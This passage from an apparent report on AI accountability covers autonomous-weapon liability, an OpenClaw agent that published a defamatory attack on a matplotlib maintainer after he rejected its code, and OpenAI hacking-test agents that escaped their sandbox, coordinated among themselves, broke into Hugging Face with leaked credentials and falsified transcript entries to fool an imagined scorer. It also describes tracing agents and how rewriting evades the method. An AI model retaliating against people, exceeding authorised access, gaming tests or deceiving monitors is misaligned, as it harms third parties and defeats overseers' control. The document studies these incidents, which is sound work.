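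An operator is guilty of a war crime only if they had the required state of mind. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes in Libya under the 2011 Security Council resolution that imposed the embargo. The obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under the court's statute, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have held that awareness of a risk is not enough, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

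An operator who sends one munition over the busy road in the example takes about a 35 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, which is a serious risk but falls short of knowing that one will be hit. If the operator sends ten, and each selects at random from the vehicles it classifies as military, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is about 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to knowledge. The defence would reply that the operator directed the attack at military vehicles, and might well win. The statute has a separate crime for attacks that cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but it applies only to wars between states, and the conflict in Libya was probably a civil war.

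Commanders who order a crime are directly responsible for it. They can also be guilty through command responsibility, for which the prosecutor has to show that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
2. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
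3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But a drone cannot commit a crime, so a commander can be held responsible under this standard only if a human subordinate committed one. If the operator honestly expected the drone to attack only military vehicles, there is no such crime. English law has the same difficulty with vicarious liability for AI agents.

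Designers are even harder to convict. A designer who secretly wrote code to attack ambulances could be as guilty as a soldier who attacked them, but one who trained a poor classifier would normally be an accomplice at most. The International Criminal Court can usually convict accomplices only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Civil claims are also difficult, at least in the United States, where courts often protect military contractors that followed government-approved specifications.

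### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the problem is moral as well as legal, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such an attack. The designers could not foresee what the aircraft would learn, and may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people. The commander's orders did not determine its choice, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, and compares them to child soldiers, whom adults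 cannot fully control but who are not responsible for their own actions.

This is a version of the responsibility gap, and the usual reply is that the commander is responsible for releasing a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict. In the version Sparrow considers, armies could treat autonomous weapons like long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. Sparrow objects that if the weapon really chooses its targets, the comparison with a shell fails, and the commander is blamed for a decision the commander did not make.

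The objection works for Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which has its own reasons for breaking the law, but it is much weaker for the Kargu-2. A commander can know that a busy road is a bad place to use the drone without knowing which car its classifier will mistake for a military truck. The commander also chooses whether to launch, when, and how many drones to use. It is fair to blame somebody for taking an unreasonable risk, even if the particular death surprised them. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same applies to a death caused by a carefully aimed shell.

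The reply depends on what the commander knew. Suppose the manufacturer measured the 1 per cent error rate on clear pictures of a desert, and the rate in smoke is 10 per cent. More than four in five of the drone's targets on the busy road would then be civilian. If the commander had no reason to doubt the 1 per cent figure, most of the blame belongs to whoever tested the drone or bought it without asking about smoke. A reckless commander who deserves blame may still not have committed a crime under the International Criminal Court's statute, although a national military code might punish carelessness.

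Greater accuracy would not answer Sparrow's objection that nobody is responsible for the deaths, however few they are. But in a 2013 passage that Rešlová reprints, Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, wrote that there might even be a duty to use robots if they could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. For somebody in a convoy, a lower chance of being wrongfully killed is probably worth more than having someone to hold responsible.

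### The rules in late 2026

Countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review each new weapon they develop or acquire, and decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Libya has joined, so its government arguably had to review the Kargu-2. Turkey and the United States have not, though the US military reviews weapons under its own policy. A reviewer can read the rule a Harpy follows, but has to test a learned classifier on pictures that resemble the intended battlefield, and again after any retraining. Countries do not have to publish the results of their reviews.

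The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes how the directive distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. A Kargu-2 would be semi-autonomous if an operator had locked it onto a truck, and autonomous if it were searching for a truck by itself.

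Autonomous weapons that need special approval are reviewed once before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had gone through the process, so outsiders cannot check how much human judgment the department considers appropriate.

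A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego (2026)). Also in June, a Senate committee endorsed a draft law requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The draft law would also require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The reporting requirement may be more useful, because the department would have to find out what happened and record it.

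No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, where Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others proposed starting negotiations on rules. The countries decide by consensus, so any one can stop an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

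In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would limit other autonomous weapons by target, area, duration and the presence of civilians. An army could still use a Harpy against radars, within those limits, but could not send a Kargu-2 to search for soldiers by itself. To enforce that ban, inspectors would need to know which mode the drone was in, so a treaty would also have to require armies to keep the control station's logs and give them to inspectors.

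## The AI agent that published an attack on a software volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free and very widely used code library for drawing charts. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had offered a change to the library, and Shambaugh had turned it down. The UN investigators in Libya had almost no record of what the drones did, but in this case an anonymous deployer kept the records that could explain the agent's behaviour.

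### From a refused change to a "counterattack"

Matplotlib's volunteers receive many poor contributions written with AI, so they accept new code only if a human can show that they understand it, as Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer, often with little supervision. It had chosen to replace one function with a faster equivalent, a task reserved for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make it, because the maintainers use such tasks to teach newcomers.

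The agent's first attempt replaced all 52 uses of the function and failed the automatic checks almost immediately, according to its blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026). It then narrowed the change to three places and measured a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the task was for humans. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

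On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked up Shambaugh's earlier work and called him a hypocrite because matplotlib had accepted a 25 per cent speed-up from him but rejected the agent's 36 per cent one. It blamed the refusal on insecurity and prejudice, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. It also posted a link under the closed request with the words "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, copied to his blog.

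The agent described these events in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It listed the article and the comment under the heading "Counterattack", and its lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later apologised, but the article stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

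### The deployer's statement and the character file

About six days after the article appeared, the deployer came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the deployer described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's instructions were to find bugs, fix them and blog frequently about the work, so that the deployer could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported someone's comment, the deployer usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

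The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed that their only reply to the agent's reports of bad reactions was "you should act more professional". One clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably because a "not" was left out.

The deployer also released the agent's SOUL.md, a file in which OpenClaw users describe their agent's character and which the agent reads in each session. This one began with "Your a scientific programming God!" and later included "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

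A character file falls somewhere between an instruction and emergent behaviour. In the refund example, the agent paid the exact sum that the manager had mistyped, but SOUL.md doesn't mention Shambaugh, articles about people or revenge. It describes a manner, and the model has to infer what an agent with that manner would do when a volunteer refuses its code. The fewer acts that would satisfy a file, the closer it is to an order. "Attack anyone who rejects your work" can be satisfied in few ways, whereas an agent can have strong opinions in many harmless ways, such as by preferring one sorting algorithm to another.

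### What could explain the attack

The deployer may have told the agent to write the article. The deployer could message the agent at any time, could have made up the statement and the file, and has avoided consequences by staying anonymous. Profit is another possible motive, because somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might produce such an article by itself, but pointed out that a user could easily prompt one to do it. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media refers to an "alleged AI agent" and complains that people overhype such systems.

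The main evidence that nobody ordered the article is a timeline Shambaugh built from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's volunteers discuss code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours in. Together with the speed and style of the writing, this nearly rules out a person composing the article by hand. It is much weaker evidence that nobody asked for the article, because a short instruction from the deployer in the seventh hour would have left the same timeline. Only the messages between the deployer and the agent could rule that out, and the deployer has not released them.

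If nobody ordered the attack, the character file is the most obvious explanation. An agent that had read "Don't stand down" might well treat a refusal as bullying. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, which suggests that the deployer wrote at least those. The agent separately published a copy that matches the deployer's except for some missing lines at the end. But a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes called the configuration "very tame", and the attack broke the file's one real rule.

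The deployer, who released the file after the attack, also does not know when "Don't stand down" or the free speech line entered it or last changed. The file included an instruction to update it as the agent learned, and the agent had just listed "Fight back" among its lessons. So the most incriminating line could be a result of the quarrel rather than a cause of it. A dated copy from before 11 February would show whether the line was already there. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the deployer came forward.

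The agent may also have made the file more combative through its own edits before the quarrel. OpenClaw's default version contains the sentence "This file is yours to evolve", and many of the lines in Rathbun's version read like AI prose. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up attitudes there. It is closer to Matthias's learning machine than most language models are, because it could rewrite its own standing instructions after release, even though the model's weights did not change. But those edits would be ordinary text, which the deployer could have read at any time. The file also included an instruction to notify the user of any change, so the missing messages might show who wrote what.

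The remaining possibility is that the model would have done much the same with almost any character file. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of agents misbehaving outside laboratories, attributes the article to "strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting". That explanation leaves out the character file, which was neither strategic misalignment nor a malicious prompt. Because the deployer's intentions on the point were "respond how you want", it is also hard to say that the agent acted against them. The deployer switched between models from several companies and has not identified the one that wrote the article.

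An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give each likely model the same refusal, the same tools and an empty blog, and run it 100 times with OpenClaw's default file, 100 times with Rathbun's, and 100 times with Rathbun's minus "Don't stand down". If the three sets produced 1, 30 and 5 attacks, that line would be the main cause, and it would matter a great deal who wrote it and when. If all three produced about 30, the model would be the more likely cause. The experiment could not detect whether someone had secretly ordered the attack, since it would show only what the agent was likely to do without such an order.

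The agent's own account is not enough to establish what its instructions were. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, it wrote that guidance on handling maintainers came only after the incident, which supports the deployer's account. But in the same comment it seemed to treat itself as its own deployer. One of Shambaugh's readers also reported that strangers had filled the agent's pages with prompt injection attempts, so its later statements may partly reflect that text.

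Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. For the last possibility, he cites a finding that humans posing as agents produced an estimated 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook. If the agent did act without direction, he thinks the most likely explanation is that the deployer wrote some provocative lines, the agent added others, and nobody paid much attention. This explanation fits the public evidence best, but nearly all the evidence favouring it over a direct order comes from the deployer.

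### Finding the deployer

Shambaugh knew within hours what the agent had done, but not who had deployed it. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook requires only an unverified X account. The deployer had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. Shambaugh learned more only because the deployer chose to write to him. The deployer could post to the agent's blog, which is good evidence of control over the agent but does not prove that the deployer's statement is true. Shambaugh has since found clues to the deployer's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

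Tracing such an agent is probably possible, though Shambaugh calls it impossible in practice. In the United States he could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub to disclose its account records, then follow those to an internet or hosting company. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) accept that investigators can solve individual cases this way, but think it is too slow for the number of incidents they expect. Large organisations face the same difficulty. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, spent days in 2026 not knowing whose agents had attacked it.

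Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker method for agents that use a model on an AI company's servers. The victim can see what the agent does but cannot tell which account is behind it. The AI company has that information and the text passing through the model, but it cannot see the harm. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, therefore places distinctive content where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. It notes the time and asks AI companies to search their logs for the code in a narrow window around that time. A company that finds it can warn or suspend the account holder, or disclose their name under a court order.

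When the deployer did not try to hide, the search found every code the researchers had put in a conversation or a server's response. A deployer who wants to hide can have another program reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys exact codes. For that case, the researchers mark the content with a combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and topic or a web page's purpose and layout. The next table gives results with five features, where the search required at least three to match in conversations and at least four elsewhere.

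| Where the agent read the marks | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Rewriting messages to evade the method almost defeats it in conversations, although a search using nine features still found 84.7 per cent of the conversations. The rewriting also damages the agent's work, since in that test it removed about a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages.

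Even an error rate of 1.5 per cent is a serious limit, because it would implicate about 150 innocent accounts if 10,000 conversations were under way in the window. A stricter search that required six of nine features wrongly matched only 0.2 per cent, or about 20 accounts, but missed a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list of candidates for people to review. The conversations were also synthetic, and the method doesn't work for a model running on the deployer's own machine.

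Rathbun's case would have been easier than most of these tests. The agent had read Shambaugh's refusal at a known time and then published a 1,100-word article, so an AI company could have searched its logs for either text without planting anything. The deployer used several companies, so an investigator would have had to ask each of them, and each would have held only part of the record. Accounts can also be under false names. But the logs might have shown which model wrote the article, what the character file contained that day, and whether the agent received an order just before writing it.

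### Agent identifiers

Shambaugh wants rules that require agents to identify themselves, make their deployers traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce this. He contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, a technology news site that covered his story using quotations an AI had invented. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the site withdrew the article. An identifier would let a victim complain to somebody at once. It would also let a platform ban a deployer, who could otherwise return the next day with a new agent under a new name.

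One objection is that every careful user would have to register so that investigators could find a few careless or malicious ones. Chocron and colleagues designed their method to avoid universal registration and the constant exposure of people's identities. Enforcement would also be difficult, because OpenClaw is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and a fraudster would leave the identifier out. To catch unregistered agents, a platform would have to check that its other users were human, which could end anonymous accounts for people too.

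Identifiers also give deployers a reason to pass their agents off as people, because an identified agent may be refused. Rathbun's website disclosed that it was an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh refused its code because it was one.

A reasonable compromise would work like a car's number plate, with a code visible to the public and a registrar who would reveal the owner only for good reason. This would not stop determined criminals, but it might have worked on Rathbun's deployer, who seems to have been more careless than devious. Tracing agents without a code would still require AI companies' logs.

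### What the deployer could answer for

Shambaugh does not appear to have sued. To win in the United States, he would have to show that the deployer published a false statement of fact that harmed his reputation. Some of the harshest lines might not qualify. "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is a guess about his motives, and American courts generally protect opinions when readers can see the facts behind them. The invented details would better support a claim.

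The agent is not a legal person, so the claim would have to rest on the deployer's own conduct. The deployer told the agent to create a website and to blog often, and let it post without approval. A court could well treat that as publishing, much as a newspaper owner publishes articles they have never read.

The next issue is fault. A private person, as Shambaugh probably was before the article, usually has to prove that the defendant was at least careless about whether the statement was true. The deployer would be in a weak position, because language models are well known for inventing facts and this one had instructions to write publicly about its dealings with other people. A false statement about a named person is therefore a foreseeable harm, even if the deployer could say that nobody had seen an agent run a campaign over chart software before. Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier case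 outside a laboratory. Reading the article before it was published would have taken five minutes. The deployer's habit of replying "you respond, dont ask me" weakens the defence further, because the agent was offering the deployer chances to check.

A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. A deployer who never read the article can hardly have doubted it, so this rule rewards deployers for not looking, just as the Singapore test would reward a company that knew little about its own trading model. Claimants are looking for ways round this rule. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements by its AI tools, and its subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". If a claimant relies on a chatbot's account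 of what its maker knew, the court will have to decide whether that account is any more reliable than Rathbun's comments about its deployer.

The agent reported the criticism to the deployer, and Shambaugh's reply was public by 12 February. From then on, the deployer would find it harder to plead ignorance of what the article contained, yet the agent kept running for days and the article stayed up. Some American courts treat a person who knowingly leaves a libel on property they control as having published it.

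If the character file encouraged hostility, the deployer's carelessness is easier to prove, because someone who tells an agent never to stand down and then lets it publish without review has more reason to expect an attack than someone who uses a neutral file. The rule against being an asshole would help the deployer a little, but it is too vague to be a good substitute for reading the posts. If the agent wrote the hostile lines itself, the deployer would be at fault for letting it rewrite the file and not checking the result.

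Hostility is much weaker evidence of actual malice, which means disregard for the truth rather than ill will. An agent can follow instructions to be combative and still get its facts right. An instruction such as "make something up if you have to" would be much stronger evidence, but SOUL.md contains nothing like it.

English law depends less on the deployer's state of mind. A claimant does not normally have to prove that the author or publisher was careless, and the defendant must prove that a damaging statement was true. But the claimant must show serious harm to reputation, and Shambaugh has called the attack on him "ineffectual". A negligence claim would probably add little in either country, since courts usually deal with damage to reputation under defamation law.

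Shambaugh calls the difference between a malicious deployer and a badly supervised agent "a distinction with little difference". That is largely true for the person under attack, and a claim based on carelessness could succeed in either case. But the distinction would matter for blackmail, which he fears agents will try next. Blackmail requires intent, so a deployer who gave no order would probably be innocent of it. A deployer who did give the order would therefore have a strong reason to blame the agent and delete the messages.

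## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to complete a hacking exercise on its own computers. It had both developed and deployed the agents, and it let outsiders see far more of the record than Rathbun's deployer released. The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

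### A hacking exercise with impossible tasks

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacker has to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, from inside a protected system. The flag is useful only as proof that the hacker got in. AI companies use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack, and OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent a program to attack and a known weakness in it. The agents' instructions were to use only that weakness, and included a warning that any other route would count as a failure.

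Some of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators say this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22 per cent, that none of its models had ever solved.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, later gave the US Senate a figure of about 10,000. About 95 per cent of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but all the agents fetched software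 from one shared server.

Late on 8 July an agent concluded its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents on the shared server, so it left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also divided the work. An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a larger computing budget, took over the founder's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others useful information. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

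On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. More than 90 per cent of the agents then active on the board soon joined in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure.

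### How long it lasted, and the five days before OpenAI came forward

Accounts of the attack's length differ because they cover different periods. Hugging Face's reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only the last two and a half of those days. This is consistent with OpenAI's published log, which records a Hugging Face server first disclosing private data at 04:38 on 11 July.

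The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* assigns all 17,600 actions to the shorter period, but the count starts two days before that period. The count is also a minimum, because it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. An early report, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), gave the number as "tens of thousands".

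Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said that the agents were its own:

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems leads its staff to stop the ExploitGym tests |
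| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compare evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" but could not identify the owner. The company contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were involved, according to The Decoder. Yet Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's shared server, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials. Once the companies compared their information, they made the connection in about a day.

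The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, in which agents were taking control of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that attack, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate that day, and the tests would have gone on running, perhaps for much longer.

### What OpenAI asked for and what it did not

OpenAI had assigned the agents to hack, so hacking is not in itself a sign that something went wrong. Each agent's assignment covered one weakness in one target program.

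OpenAI had also switched off its usual filters for dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The agents ran without the system prompt OpenAI uses to tell its coding product to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the coding product's normal prompt and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many steps of the attack.

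Switching off the safeguards removed an obstacle but did not authorise an attack on another company, since the instructions still limited each agent to its own target. The decision to switch them off matters more to whether OpenAI was careless, because it was then relying on the sandbox to protect everybody else.

The message board is harder to classify. The agents had permission to use the shared server, and the minimal access they needed to install software also let them post messages. OpenAI had not asked these agents to talk to one another, but it had rewarded its models in training for cooperating through an official tool, and it believes they extended that habit to improvised channels.

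Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to do the rest, which included escaping to the internet, using strangers' credentials, breaking into Hugging Face and falsifying records. But some agents were following instructions from other agents. In a sample of 100 that joined the attack, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, or the division of labour, as a reason. Like the automatically revised pricing prompts, these instructions are on record but no person wrote them, and in this case no person had chosen their goal either.

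The habits behind the attack came at least partly from training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original exactly and received a reward for it. OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing both increased as training went on. Serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply in one of those runs. The model had also trained while agents were using an earlier message board on the same server.

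The attack was therefore emergent, in that nobody wrote, requested or planned it. But OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded several of the habits that led to it, so the company is much more closely connected to the cause than the word "emergent" suggests.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring their work. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an AI scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They looked for ways to deceive this scorer, and thought Hugging Face might have records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked.

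These agents went to Hugging Face because they believed such a scorer existed, but OpenAI had never set one up. In METR's understanding, any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

The evidence on motive is good but not conclusive. An AI classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. When the AI chose one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

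OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. This disagreement matters more for preventing another attack than for assigning blame. Keeping test answers off Hugging Face, for example, would not have deterred agents that were looking for the scorer. In both accounts, the agents broke in deliberately to cheat on a test, and METR does not list harming Hugging Face among their motives.

Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged the same limit but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a human or another outsider, but none that did.

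If employees had written these notes, a prosecutor would have excellent evidence of knowledge. But as with the AI-written messages to investors, the agents' knowledge does not count as the company's, and OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

### The investigation as evidence

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on site at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

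On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 selected transcripts and thought that "PHASEONE", a word they kept finding, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. Later, with a larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the main coordinator.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One passage that OpenAI cut concerns how it trained and used the research model, which a claimant would want to know when trying to establish the cause. OpenAI also limited the published version to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100.

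The investigators could not question the research model, or re-run it from a chosen point in a transcript to see whether it would act differently, because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked even its own researchers from using it. A court could presumably still order tests, since OpenAI says it moved the model to restricted storage and does not say it deleted it.

Most transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless diagnostic. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected them.

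About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which did not match what the agent had done. The agents were trying out ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI and METR may mean different logs, but neither explains the difference.

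The message board and Hugging Face's own records also show that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the falsified entries do not put that in doubt. But if a lawsuit depended on whether one agent ran a particular command, its transcript would not be enough. This applies to the other 93 per cent as well, since METR may have missed some falsification. A careful investigator would look for a matching entry in a record that the agent could not reach, such as a log kept by the victim.

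The agents' written reasoning is probably more trustworthy on this point than the record of their actions. The agents were not interested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Future investigators may find such reasoning harder to use. Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate that one OpenAI model had already produced reasoning in 2025 that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand.

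### Was the inquiry too narrow?

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events during training in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled the incident. A critic can reasonably object that a company should not set the limits of an inquiry into its own conduct and then edit the results. The NTSB also depended on Uber for data, but Uber could not remove passages from the NTSB's report.

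METR says it accepted these terms because no company has to admit outsiders and its work depends on good relations with developers. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgment during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI answered questions readily and supplied more data on request.

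The bargain was probably worth making, because the public learned within about six weeks what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. The objection is much stronger when it comes to the causes of the behaviour, since almost everything known about them comes from OpenAI.

METR had proposed a fuller kind of inquiry in July, before the investigation began. The table compares the questions in that proposal, as The Decoder summarises them, with what the August report covered.

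| Question for a full inquiry | Covered in August? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | In part; not how well they worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident? | Yes |
| Did they actively deceive people? | Yes |
| Did different copies of a model work together? | Yes |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
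| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | No; OpenAI gives its own account |
| Did the behaviour emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | No; OpenAI gives its own account |
| Would the developer's planned remedies address the causes? | No |

To answer the last four, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar conduct. Ideally, investigators would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take months.

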